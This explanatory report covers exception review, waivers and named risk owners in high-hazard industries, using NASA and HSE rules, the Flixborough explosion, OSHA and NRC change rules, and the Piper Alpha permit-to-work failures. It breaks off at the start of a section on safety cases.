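# Exception review and named accountable owners for risky changes: high-hazard industries and AI deployment

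## What exception review and a named owner are

Exception review and named ownership are two administrative controls that high-hazard industries use when someone wants to depart from a safety rule or do risky work. In exception review, someone other than the requester examines the departure before it takes effect. Under named ownership, one identified person answers for the departure and has the authority to stop it. Chemical plants, offshore oil platforms, space agencies and armed forces all have some version of these controls, usually under different names. AI companies face comparable decisions when they change a model, or the safeguards around one, that people already use.

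To see how the procedure works, suppose a chemical plant keeps a flammable liquid in a tank. If the level gets too high, a sensor sets off an alarm in the control room and an operator shuts the inlet valve. The sensor's readings have begun to drift, and a technician wants to switch the alarm off for a day to replace it. Organisations including NASA and Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), have written rules for jobs like this one.

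### From request to record

A baseline rule is a written safety requirement that applies unless someone has granted an exception. On this tank, the rule is that the high-level alarm stays in service whenever the tank holds liquid, so the technician cannot pull the fuse then without an exception. *Bypassing Safety Controls*, one of nine "Life Saving Rules" promoted by the British offshore industry's safety body, Step Change in Safety, requires workers to obtain authorisation before they disable safety equipment, deviate from a procedure or cross a barrier. That rule covers alarms, which the Energy Institute's *Bypassing safety controls*, a campaign flyer from a professional body for the energy industry, lists among safety-critical controls, along with guards and interlocks.

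The technician needs an exception, meaning any permitted departure from a baseline rule. Waivers, deviations, overrides and exemptions are all kinds of exception. A waiver is an exception granted formally and in writing by someone with the authority to do so. Usage varies. In NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010), "deviation" covers relief granted before a requirement comes under formal change control, "waiver" covers relief granted afterwards, and "exception" is no longer used. Under the agency's current rule, *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021), every requirement stays in force until someone formally grants relief, and asking for relief is a normal part of getting the requirements right. If asking counted as an admission of failure, a plant would probably see fewer requests but just as many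 silent alarms.

NASA asks for a written request that states which rule is at issue, what the departure is, why compliance is impossible or undesirable, how the risk changes for the public, the workforce and property, when compliance will return (if ever), and what other steps will limit the risk in the meantime. The requester must also confirm that the departure does not conflict with federal law, because NASA cannot waive outside regulations. Likewise, no one at the plant, including its manager, can waive the alarm if the law requires it.

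The next step is the hazard assessment, which estimates how much the risk rises while the alarm is off. This depends on how much the alarm was reducing the risk. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* defines a "safety instrumented alarm function" as one that reduces risk by a factor of more than ten, but many plant alarms are not claimed to do this. An alarm also needs a person to respond to it. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance for major-hazard sites, gives the typical assumption that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly one time in ten.

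Some rough arithmetic shows what is at stake. Say that filling goes wrong once a year on average, and that the alarm and the operator together catch nine out of ten of these events. The plant then expects 0.1 overfills a year. Switch the alarm off for one day, with nothing in its place, and the figure for that year rises to about 0.102. Leave it off for thirty days because nobody remembered to switch it back on, and the figure is about 0.17. Leave it off all year and it is 1. So the one-day job adds very little risk, and nearly all of the danger lies in the day turning into a month. (This assumes that an overfill is no likelier on a maintenance day than on any other, which is generous.)

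The technician may also not know who else depends on the alarm. For example, the site's fire study might be based on the tank having a working alarm. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* explain that the next level of management is told about a waiver because people higher up may have used the requirement in a larger risk analysis that those who want to waive it don't know about.

An engineer who does not report to the maintenance or production manager now reviews the request. NASA's briefing *Technical Authority Process* states the principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work". NASA gives such reviews to what is generally called an independent technical authority, a body that owns the safety requirements and decides on exceptions but is not responsible for schedule or cost. The briefing barred an engineer who held both a technical authority post and a programme job from deciding on a waiver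 unless a second engineer, without the double role, agreed. For offshore work, the independent reviewer may be onshore. HSE advised having onshore specialists authorise the risk assessment for any isolation (sealing off equipment before work on it) that falls short of the baseline standard, according to *HSE webinar follow-up*, a question-and-answer report in the trade magazine HSM.

The reviewer can approve the exception on condition that the plant takes a compensating measure, an extra precaution that stays in place as long as the exception is in force. The plant could post a second operator at a separate level gauge, or stop filling the tank for the day. Posting the operator is the weaker choice, because that person can also miss things. HSE accepts an operator failure rate as low as one in a hundred only where a site has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and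 keeps checking them.

NASA's 2010 standard distinguishes concurrence, approval and acceptance, which tend to look alike when each is recorded as a signature. Concurrence is a recorded opinion that carries no authority. Approval is the technical authority's decision that the request is within policy. Acceptance means that a manager senior to the requester agrees to the change in risk and takes responsibility for the consequences. The technical authority's signature neither accepts the risk nor authorises the work to start, and relief from the requirement takes effect only after both approval and acceptance.

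The accountable owner of a risky change is the manager who accepts the risk. This one named person must answer for the change and has the authority to stop it. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) assigns each decision to accept a risk to a single individual "rather than to a committee or group of individuals".

Here, the "responsible" people do the work and the "accountable" person answers for it. The technician is responsible for fitting the sensor and the second operator for watching the gauge, while the area manager is accountable for both of them. HSE's *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* uses "responsible" in this sense for workers who must take the precautions assigned to them. (A permit to work is a signed document that authorises one hazardous job, at one place, for a limited time, under stated precautions.) A manager can delegate tasks while remaining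 accountable for them. Under *SMP09* (2007), the UK Ministry of Defence's procedure for accepting risk, the project team leader may delegate the running of the procedure to a safety manager but remains accountable for its completion. NASA likewise holds managers accountable for decisions that their subordinates carried out.

The exception also needs an expiry, the date or event at which it ends unless someone reviews it again. For the tank, that might be six o'clock the same evening, when the job goes back to the reviewer if the new sensor has not arrived. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI process safety management framework element 12* sets the same limit for temporary changes in general, which may not exceed their authorised scope or time without fresh review and approval. The guidance covers management of change, the procedure by which a plant reviews and authorises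 any change other than a like-for-like replacement. A different sensor model or new alarm software would therefore need this review, but an identical sensor would not. The discipline owes much to the Flixborough explosion of 1974.

The alarm then has to be switched back on. HSE treats resetting it as part of managing an override, along with authorisation, security, recording, monitoring and review, and expects a test after maintenance. Someone should expose the new sensor to a high level and check that the alarm sounds in the control room.

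The last step is to keep a record. NASA centres send headquarters a copy of each decided request, including refusals, within ten calendar days, and the file must contain any concerns people raised during the process. Keeping the refusals makes it harder to take the same request to different people until someone agrees. A file with twelve requests against the same alarm is also evidence that the alarm or the rule is bad.

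The tank job is a one-off exception. A standing exception covers a whole class of cases or continues indefinitely. NASA's "fleet waiver" applies to everything that shares a design or operation, such as every Delta II rocket of a given model. It saves a great deal of repeated paperwork, but one review has to be right for cases that nobody has looked at individually. In an emergency, the senior safety official and the senior manager at the worksite can together sign a "real-time waiver" for a set period, and the usual reviewers examine it at the earliest opportunity. One permitted reason is to avoid an operational constraint, so schedule pressure can influence the decision. To guard against this, NASA has someone weigh the risk of the constraint against the risk of the waiver.

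### Why administrative controls rank low

Safety specialists rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency CDC, lists five levels, generally from most to least effective. Elimination removes the hazard, as when the plant empties the tank before the work begins. Substitution replaces it with something safer, such as a less flammable liquid. Engineering controls add a physical or automatic barrier; on the tank, that could be a trip that automatically closes the inlet valve when the level is high. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, restricted access, permits and sign-offs. Personal protective equipment, such as flame-resistant clothing, comes last.

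According to CDC, the top three levels, down to and including engineering controls, work without significant human interaction, whereas administrative controls and protective equipment demand continual effort from workers and their supervisors. HSE's one-in-ten figure gives a rough sense of the effect of relying on people in this way. An automatic trip needs sound design and regular testing, while a sign-off needs somebody to do it properly on every job, even at the end of a night shift.

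Exception review and named ownership are administrative controls, so they inherit this weakness. People also often want an exception so that they can take a stronger control out of service. Switching off the automatic trip and posting a watcher would replace an engineering control with an administrative one, and good paperwork does not make up for the lost protection. A good reviewer therefore looks for controls higher in the hierarchy before accepting a watcher, and asks whether the plant can stop filling the tank or empty it first. NASA accepts a safety risk only with a finding that people have done everything practical to eliminate or reduce it.

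MOD's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance*, a later version of the British procedure, applies a similar test to each risk and to the total risk. The total is easy to miss because five alarms could be off on the same afternoon, each with a form that is reasonable on its own. The ministry requires this review before anyone finalises the project's safety case report. That report sets out the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a given setting.

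### Why each control needs the other

Exception review guards against unexamined exceptions, and naming an owner guards against risks that everyone assumes someone else is handling. A plant can prevent one of these failures and still be exposed to the other.

Review can fail without an owner. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* recommends that several departments, such as operations, technical, safety and quality, authorise operating procedures. This is sensible because each will notice different things. But each of the four signatories may believe that the other three checked the hard part. And if the sensor hasn't arrived by six o'clock, none of them has the job of stopping the filling.

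Without a reviewer, naming an owner mostly establishes whom to blame if the change goes wrong. The production manager may be conscientious and may have signed knowing they were answerable, but they also answer for output and cannot weigh a dependency, such as the fire study, that nobody has pointed out.

Using exception review and a named owner together may not always be stronger than using either alone. An owner can avoid responsibility by pointing to the reviewer's approval, and a reviewer can be less careful because the owner carries the risk. NASA tries to address this by also holding the technical authority accountable, but only for its judgement that the technical case is sound, that the manager has the authority to decide, and that the risk is acceptable. The manager still decides whether to accept the risk. Only actual cases can show whether people behave this way under pressure.

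### Five questions for any case

1. What counted as a departure? Whoever decides this decides whether any review takes place. NASA lets local officials adapt a requirement without a waiver if the new version meets the original intent and adds no risk, so a hopeful finding of "no added risk" can take a change out of the waiver process. Rewriting the rule is another way round. NASA treats a rewrite that affects safety as a decision to accept risk, and does the same when a project cancels a test it had promised.

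2. Who reviewed it? The review has to come before the change, from someone who did not ask for it and does not answer for the schedule.

3. Who owned it? A department or a committee is not an answer. The owner is a person who knew of the risk at the time and could have stopped the work.

4. When did it end? An exception with no expiry is a new baseline rule that nobody wrote down.

5. Who could say no, and what happened if they did? At NASA a technical authority that disagrees sends the decision up to the next level of management, and where human safety is at risk, the official spokesperson for the astronauts or pilots must consent on their behalf. A formal dissent against a decision taken lower down moves the request to the agency's chief of safety, under NASA's 2010 standard. A reviewer whose objection goes into the file while the work carries on has only given advice.

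## Flixborough, 1974, and the formal review of plant changes

The Flixborough works, near Scunthorpe in northern England, made caprolactam, the raw material for a type of nylon. On 1 June 1974 a bypass pipe gave way, and the explosion that followed killed 28 people. Staff had built the pipe about nine weeks earlier, in under two days. The fullest account is the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of a four-member Court of Inquiry that heard 173 witnesses.

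### The crack and the bypass

Nypro, which ran the works, heated cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, in a chain of six reactors. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so the liquid flowed downhill through the chain. The reactors were joined by short pipes 28 inches in diameter, each with a bellows, a flexible corrugated section that lets metal expand as it heats. The cyclohexane was under a pressure of 8.8 kilograms per square centimetre (eight or nine atmospheres) and at 155°C, far above its normal boiling point, so any large leak would turn to vapour at once.

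On the evening of 27 March staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor, and the next morning the plant manager found a crack about six feet long in its shell. Six managers and engineers met that day. They decided to take the reactor out, join the fourth to the sixth with a bypass, and restart. Only the area engineer was seriously concerned about restarting before anyone knew why the reactor had cracked, or whether the other five were cracking too. Everyone at the meeting thought of the bypass as routine plumbing, and nobody noticed that the two openings it would connect were at different heights.

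The largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches across. Staff calculated that it could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size would hold the pressure. But they built a dog-leg pipe, with three lengths welded at angles to step down from one opening to the other and a bellows at each end.

Pressure pushes outwards at both ends of a pipe. In a straight pipe the two forces are in line and cancel out, but the dog-leg put them at different heights, so they exerted a turning force on the pipe and pushed the bellows sideways, which bellows are not made to withstand. A pressure of 8.8 kilograms per square centimetre on a 28-inch opening produces a force of about 35 tonnes. The Court put the thrust at 38 tonnes, presumably because a bellows is a little wider than its pipe.

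Nobody at Nypro did this calculation, or consulted the British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which clearly warned against using two bellows out of line without proper support. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Scaffold poles supported the assembly from below, but nothing held it down or stopped it moving sideways.

Staff tested the bypass pipe for leaks with nitrogen, at up to 9 kilograms per square centimetre, and had the plant running again by 4 am on 1 April. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* states that no pressure testing took place, which is true only of strength tests. A strength test to the British Standard would have exceeded 11 kilograms per square centimetre, the pressure at which the plant's safety valves opened. The Court thought such a test would almost certainly have broken the bypass before any cyclohexane went back in.

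The bypass then ran for two months without trouble. At the end of May operators shut the plant down to repair an unrelated leak, and on 1 June they were warming it up again when the bypass tore away. It left two 28-inch holes, and the cloud of vapour that escaped exploded at about 4.53 pm with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. Eighteen of the dead were in the control room, and the blast would have killed many more people on a working day. It also damaged 1,821 houses.

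### Who could have stopped it

Nypro's works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in 1974 and the company had not yet replaced him. The services engineer, whose background was electrical, coordinated the department in the meantime. The Court thought him unqualified for the role and said nobody should have asked him to fill it, even briefly. The managing director and the general works manager were chemical engineers. For mechanical problems, staff could call on J. F. Hughes, an engineer at another company who visited occasionally, but nobody called him about the bypass. Hughes told the Court that he would have insisted on finding the cause of the crack and inspecting the other reactors before any restart.

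The missing calculations were a failure of review. Someone outside the rush to restart who consulted the manufacturer's guide would have seen that the pipe needed anchoring. But a reviewer must have relevant knowledge that the requester lacks. According to the Court, none of the company's senior staff could recognise the engineering problem, let alone solve it, so Nypro would have installed the same pipe even if another chemical engineer had countersigned the plan.

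The lack of proper supports was more a problem of ownership. The area engineer sketched a support bolted to the pipe's flanges and fixed to the reactor plinth, but nobody built it and he did not insist. The Court described him as reliable but badly overworked, and preoccupied with the cause of the crack and the awkward job of lifting out the reactor. It found "no overall control or planning" of the design, construction, testing or fitting, and could not establish who had first suggested the bypass. It spread the blame among many people, at board level and below, roughly as one would expect when a change has no owner.

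The Court rejected the view that Nypro put production before safety. It called the company safety conscious and its safety manager able and enthusiastic, although his place in the management structure was uncertain and he was not among the six people at the meeting. The Court concluded that the wish to restart kept people from noticing a hazard. On this account, nobody weighed and accepted the risk. That makes Flixborough a harder case for exception review than a manager knowingly breaking a rule, because people who think a change is just plumbing work have no reason to request an exception.

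### The argument over the cause

Experts disagreed about what made the bypass fail that afternoon. Some, including advisers to Nypro and the insurers, argued that a nearby 8-inch pipe had split first and caused a small explosion that brought down the bypass. The Court compared this theory to balancing ten billiard balls on top of one another, and preferred a simpler account in which pressure and temperature rose a little and the bellows buckled.

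The Court's own explanation was not very probable either. It thought the pressure could have reached 9.2 kilograms per square centimetre or slightly more, a level at which its expert gave rupture a low probability. According to calculations reported in The Chemical Engineer (2024), failure became highly likely only at 10.3 to 10.4 bar. The National Archives' *Flixborough, 1 June 1974* mentions later theories, notably from the engineer Ralph King. The dispute matters less for the review of changes, because all parties at the inquiry agreed that the main explosion came from the rupture of the bypass, and a properly designed bypass would have had a much better chance of surviving whatever happened nearby.

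### What the American rule requires

The Court recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standard as the original plant. In the United States, management of change became a legal duty when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, issued *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992).

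Paragraph (l) of OSHA's current standard, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119), contains the requirements for changes. The standard applies, with some exemptions, to processes that hold more than set quantities of listed chemicals, or 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid.

An employer must have a written procedure for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect the process. The only exclusion is a "replacement in kind", defined as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A part that looks the same and fits the same bolts can still fail to meet that specification. The exclusion also depends on the specification being complete. If nobody wrote down that a gasket had to resist a certain acid, a gasket that dissolves in that acid could pass as a replacement in kind.

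For everything else, the procedure must make sure the plant addresses five matters before the change: its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any modifications to operating procedures, the time it needs, and the authorisation it requires. The employer must inform and train the affected workers, including contractors, before startup, and must update the plant's safety information and operating procedures. A modification large enough to alter the safety information also needs a safety review before the plant reintroduces hazardous chemicals.

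The table applies these requirements to the bypass, using the Court's findings.

| Requirement | The bypass in March 1974 |
|---|---|
| Is it a replacement in kind? | No. A bent 20-inch pipe took the place of a reactor, and nobody had written a specification for it. The full procedure would have applied. |
| Technical basis | Staff checked the flow, and the strength of a straight pipe. They did not check the dog-leg or the bellows. |
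| Effect on safety and health | Nobody assessed it. |
| Modifications to operating procedures | Operators kept to their usual practice on pressure, although the bypass could fail below the setting of the safety valves. |
| Time period | The meeting set no date for taking the bypass out. |
| Authorisation | The general works manager and five colleagues agreed to it. No suitably qualified mechanical engineer took part. |
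| Informing and training | Nobody knew that the safe limit had fallen, so nobody could tell the operators. |
| Updating safety information | The design existed only as a chalk drawing. |
| Safety review before startup | Staff tested for leaks but not for strength. |

During a warm-up, at least one control-room technician would let the pressure drift up to 9.1 or 9.2 before releasing the excess. The Court stressed that this was harmless in the plant as designed, because the safety valves would open long before anything broke. Once the bypass was in, the weakest part of the system could fail before the valves opened. The bypass had therefore made an operating practice that was safe in March dangerous by April, although the practice itself had not changed. The Court cleared the control-room staff of all blame.

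OSHA's rule requires an employer to address the "necessary time period" for a change, but it sets no maximum and does not say what happens when the period runs out. A plant that wants temporary changes to expire has to write that into its own procedure, as the Energy Institute's guidance recommends.

The bigger gap is in authorisation, because OSHA lets each employer decide who must approve a change. Paragraph (l) does not require a reviewer who is independent of production, or a single accountable owner. The six people at Nypro could have completed and signed a form in good faith on 28 March. The line on technical basis would probably have led someone to ask for a calculation. That might have been enough, but only if someone in the room had realised that a calculation for a straight pipe was inadequate.

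### Sorting changes at nuclear plants

American nuclear regulation instead lets a plant's operator make many changes without prior approval, but requires it for the rest. 10 CFR 50.59 sets out which changes need approval (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*). Its baseline is the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents its designers considered and the calculations showing that it would withstand them.

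An operator needs a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before any change that would do one of eight things:

1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
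5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
8. depart from a method of calculation on which the safety case rests.

A change that alters the licence's technical specifications also needs an amendment. If none of this applies, the operator can go ahead, but it must keep a written evaluation explaining why the change needed no amendment and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

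Sorting the changes lets a regulator with limited staff concentrate on those most likely to matter. It also takes the hardest decisions away from the people with a schedule to keep, which OSHA's paragraph (l) does not do. The operator has to justify each "no" in writing, so an inspector can later find any wrong ones, though by then the change may have been in place for two years.

The operator decides which changes need the regulator's approval, which is an obvious weakness because "more than minimal" is a matter of judgement. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, told the commissioners that industry practice or position differed in some areas from what NRC staff expected. The NRC revised the criteria two years later in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999).

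Small increases can also add up. Each change is compared with a safety report that counts as including the changes the operator has already evaluated, so the baseline moves. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator treats a 5% rise in the frequency of some accident as minimal. Ten such changes in a row would raise the frequency by 63%, and none of them would need approval. Someone reading the two-yearly summaries could notice the trend only by looking at the changes together.

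A more basic problem is that most of the criteria compare a change with an existing analysis, and the two about new kinds of accident or malfunction depend on somebody imagining one. The Court found that nobody involved in designing or building the Flixborough plant had imagined a major disaster happening in an instant. An equivalent safety report for the plant would therefore have omitted such an accident, and six people who saw the change as a plumbing job could honestly have answered "no" to all eight questions.

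The NRC now wants to loosen the sorting. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed NRC rule that Power Magazine dates to 1 July 2026, would let operators use numerical risk results to show that an increase in frequency or likelihood is no more than minimal. It would also let them change calculation methods without the NRC review now required, provided they adopt an acceptable programme for checking their models. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the regulations had not kept pace with new technologies and energy needs. Numerical results could well make "minimal" less open to interpretation, but they don't account for failures that a risk model's builders left out. The second change would also move part of the checking from the regulator to the company that wants to make the change.

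### Changes that nobody treats as changes

Both rules take effect only when somebody recognises a change. AXA XL Risk Consulting's *Replacement in Kind* (2020), an insurer's guideline, describes recognising a change as one of the more basic problems in managing change. Software companies have had similar trouble with updates that fall outside their own definitions.

One example at Flixborough came before the bypass. The fifth reactor cracked because staff had dealt with a small leak of cyclohexane by spraying cooling water over the outside of the vessel, and nitrates in the water attacked the steel. *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster* (Mundy, 2024) includes the spray in its account. Under the American rule, the spray would arguably have counted as a change to a procedure, or to the chemicals in contact with the plant. But spraying water on a leak looks like housekeeping,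 and it is hard to imagine anyone at Nypro filling in a form for it.

The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, pointed out this kind of gap in its 2001 bulletin *Management of Change*. One of its two cases was a fire at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, in November 1998. A storm cut the power and left a large drum partly full of hot, heavy oil, which staff could not cool in the usual way. They let it stand for about a day and a half, then opened it, believing the oil had cooled enough. Hot oil poured out and caught fire, killing six workers. The workers were handling an abnormal situation by an unusual method, though nobody had altered any equipment. The Board advised companies to apply change review to such operational deviations as well as to planned modifications.

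Sometimes a company starts the procedure and does not finish it. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, all of them in or near temporary office trailers. The refinery's change procedure covered trailers. The Board's 2007 report describes how staff began a review of the largest one, and how people moved in while the review's action items, including a question about its location, were still open. A plant manager looking at the files would have found a review for that trailer. (The Board investigates accidents, so its cases cannot show how often such reviews succeed. A dangerous change that a reviewer stops rarely gets a public report.)

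The Board also found that BP had not properly assessed how changes in people, policies and organisation at Texas City would affect safety. On the day of the explosion, a single control-room operator was running three process units. The Board recommended that OSHA require reviews of mergers, reorganisations, changes in staffing levels or experience, and policy changes such as budget cuts.

Staffing and organizational changes are easy to leave out of a change procedure, because engineers usually write the procedure and other departments decide on these changes. Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, an article from an employment law firm, urges personnel managers to think of mergers and layoffs as changes that need review too. One reasonable objection is that a large plant changes its staff every week, and a full hazard review of every resignation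 would make the important ones easy to miss. A short list of posts that the plant cannot safely leave empty would resolve most of this problem. The Court suggested something similar in 1975, when it advised special care over any decision normally made by the holder of a vacant post.

As of October 2025, paragraph (l) of OSHA's standard still listed changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but did not mention staff or organisation. Under that wording, the bypass would clearly have needed a review, but the works engineer's departure alone would not have.

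## Piper Alpha, 1988, and the permit to work

Management of change covers alterations to a plant. Most maintenance leaves a plant as it was, but it can put a pump out of action or leave a valve on a workbench for a few hours. During those hours sites rely on the permit to work, the signed authorisation for a single job. On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea had permits open for two jobs on the same pump, and the night shift knew about only one of them. The explosions and fires that night killed 167 people: 165 of the 226 on board, and two crew members of a rescue boat. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which sat for 180 days and reported in November 1990.

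### The pump and the missing valve

The oil company Occidental operated Piper Alpha, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. The heavier parts of the gas from its wells, mainly propane, condensed into a liquid called condensate. Two pumps, A and B, injected this liquid into the oil going ashore, with one running and the other on standby. Each pump had a relief valve, which opens if the pressure rises too high.

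On 6 July pump A was out of service, awaiting work on its drive coupling. Under a separate permit, a maintenance crew had removed the pump's relief valve for testing and covered the open pipe with a blind flange, a flat metal plate. The valve was ready to go back before the day shift ended at 6 pm, but no lifting gear was available to hoist it into place. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), an American industry body's summary of Cullen's report, the crew left the job for the morning rather than work overtime. Their supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators that the valve was still off.

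Steve Rae, an electrician who survived, told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018) that the platform typically shut down for three to six weeks in summer while crews tested the relief valves. In 1988, he said, Occidental chose to keep producing during the tests. Nobody would have needed pump A that night if the platform had been shut down.

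At about 21.45 pump B tripped, and the operators could not restart it. Pump A was the obvious alternative. The operators knew it was out for maintenance, but they also knew that the work had not begun and that the fault was not especially serious. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, think it would have been reasonable to consider using pump A. The missing valve belonged one floor up, about 8 metres above the pump and 15 metres away, so the operators could not easily see that it was gone. To return pump A to service, they had to restore its electrical supply, reconnect the air that worked its valves, and open those valves from a panel beside it.

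Cullen concluded that they had most likely done this, and that condensate had leaked past the blind flange, which nobody had fully tightened or pressure-tested. As little as 30 kilograms escaping over 30 seconds could have caused the first explosion at about 22.00. Three gas pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to other installations then burst at about 22.20, 22.50 and 23.20. Eighty-one people died in the living quarters while waiting for instructions.

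The leak at the flange is the most likely explanation, but it is an inference, largely from what survivors saw and heard. Most of the wreckage sank, none of the platform's senior managers survived, and Cullen could not conclusively rule out many of the rival explanations. The evidence on how people used permits is firmer, because it covers months of ordinary work and doesn't depend on what happened at the pump.

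### Whose signature means what

HSE published its current guidance on permits, HSG250, in 2005. Job titles differ between sites, but the roles HSE describes are much the same everywhere. Someone requests the job. An issuing authority, normally from the team that runs the equipment, decides on the precautions and issues the permit. A performing authority, usually the supervisor or technician in charge of the work, accepts the permit and becomes its holder.

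Before the work starts, someone isolates the equipment from every source of power, pressure and fluid. For a pump, this could mean locking the electrical breaker open and closing the valves on either side. A stronger method is to insert a solid plate into the pipe, or to close two valves in a row and leave a vent open between them. Each signature on the permit records something different.

| Stage | Who signs | What the signature means |
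|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The person who isolated the equipment | The isolations listed on the permit are in place. |
| Issue | Issuing authority | The precautions are in place, and the work may go ahead between the stated times. |
| Acceptance | Performing authority | The holder understands the job, its hazards and its precautions, and has explained them to the crew. |
| Extension or shift handover | Those taking over the work and its control | Someone has checked that the equipment is still safe to work on, and the new crew knows the hazards. The permit has a new expiry time. |
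| Hand-back | Performing authority, then issuing authority | The work is finished, and the equipment is ready for testing. |
| Cancellation | Issuing authority | The equipment has passed its tests and is back in service. |

The requester's signature confirms only that somebody wants the work done, and the fitter who signs for hand-back can vouch only for their own job. The form therefore also has a space for cross-references, where the issuer lists any other permits or isolations affecting the same equipment. HSE wants copies displayed at the worksite and in the control room so that the people running the plant can see which permits are open.

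The IChemE Safety Centre, part of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, defines a suspended permit as one for incomplete work that must not resume until someone reissues the permit. Isolations may still be in force and parts may still be missing, so in its guidance HSE treats a suspended permit as live until someone cancels it. HSE also asks for a record of the state in which the crew left the plant and how that affects other work.

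Setting an expiry time on permits does not solve this problem, because permission to work on Piper Alpha's valve could lapse at six o'clock while the hole in the pipework remained. Expiry does stop a tired crew from continuing to work under the previous day's gas test. The IChemE Safety Centre gives the example of limiting permits for high-risk work to twelve hours or the end of the shift.

### Two permits and no one with both

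The two permits for pump A were not cross-referenced. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, one was probably in the control room and the other in the safety office. Rae instead said that someone had failed to put the valve permit in the right tray. Wherever it was, an operator would have had trouble finding it, because the safety office filed suspended permits by trade rather than by location. Filing by trade helps a supervisor check what the fitters are doing, but an operator about to start a pump needs to know about all the work done on it.

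The valve permit had a named holder who knew that day that the valve was off, but then the shift changed. Occidental's procedure required maintenance and operations staff to meet at the end of a job, inspect the site and sign the permit together. The operators were busy with their own handover at that hour, so maintenance staff routinely signed alone and left the permit in the control room or the safety office. The lead operators did not go through suspended permits with each other. On 6 July the handover covered the pump work but not the valve, which neither the control-room log nor the maintenance log mentioned.

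So from 6 pm nobody on duty was responsible for the open pipe. This could happen because the crew had stopped work until the morning, and a job that no one is doing doesn't seem to need a permit holder. Passing the permit to a night-shift fitter would have helped only if that fitter had also told the operators, who might start the pump.

A better arrangement would have made one person on each shift responsible for the pump itself, whatever jobs were open on it. That person would receive a list of those jobs at handover, and nobody could restart the pump without their agreement. Piper Alpha's system was supposed to provide something like this. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990), reporting on Cullen's findings, explained that permits came from a central point on a platform so that one job would not conflict with another, but this works only if someone there compares the permits.

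Locks would have been a useful backup. Macleod and Richardson note that the crews had not locked the isolation valves, inserted a plate or used the double-valve method. If each job had put its own lock on the pump's power supply and valves, operators removing the lock for the coupling work would have found another still in place. People can cut off a lock, but they are unlikely to do so by accident, and a lock works even when the paperwork is in the wrong tray.

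### How people used the system

Cullen found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that people did not comply with it, that they lacked adequate training and that nobody monitored it. Permits often lacked signatures or gas-test results. Operations staff often signed to suspend or close a permit without visiting the site. Cullen told a conference in 2013 that the system was inadequate even on paper and that staff had "habitually and frequently departed from" it, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury*.

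These shortcuts were all exceptions to the permit procedure, and no one reviewed them. Rae remembered going to the control room to get an electrical permit signed, finding nobody there, and waiting. It would have been quicker to leave the form on the desk, as the maintenance supervisors did. Several members of the production team had also been temporarily promoted and were not fully familiar with their new duties, much like the services engineer at Flixborough.

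The lead safety operator monitored the permits and reported no problems. Managers took the lack of bad news to mean that the permit system was working, and did not check for themselves. They had received at least two warnings that it was not. A senior maintenance technician had raised concerns at a meeting at corporate headquarters earlier in 1988. In September 1987, a contract rigger had died on the platform in an accident that exposed faults in both permits and shift handover. Occidental pleaded guilty in the legal case that followed, but made no substantial improvements to the permit system.

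The fire pumps are a clearer example of an exception that never ended. They were supposed to start automatically, but could injure a diver near their intakes. Other platforms switched their pumps to manual only while divers worked close to the intakes, which was fairly rare. Piper Alpha did so whenever divers were in the water, and there was so much diving that the pumps were on manual most of the time. An audit in 1983 recommended ending the practice. It was still going on five years later, and after the explosion no one could get through the smoke to start the pumps.

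Automatic pumps might not have saved the platform. The explosion may have broken the water main, and tests two months earlier had found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in the module where the fires were worst. But the pumps were the platform's own means of cooling the gas pipelines before they burst, and they delivered no water.

Two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, kept sending oil into the shared pipeline system, and some of it flowed back and fed the fire on Piper Alpha. Tartan began shutting down its oil production at about 22.40 and Claymore at about 23.00, an hour after the first explosion. According to Rae, Claymore's manager waited for permission from Occidental's emergency centre onshore. Macleod and Richardson think closing the oil lines sooner would probably have made a difference. A manager who feels obliged to ask before stopping production lacks, in practice,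 the authority that an accountable owner needs.

### The move to safety cases

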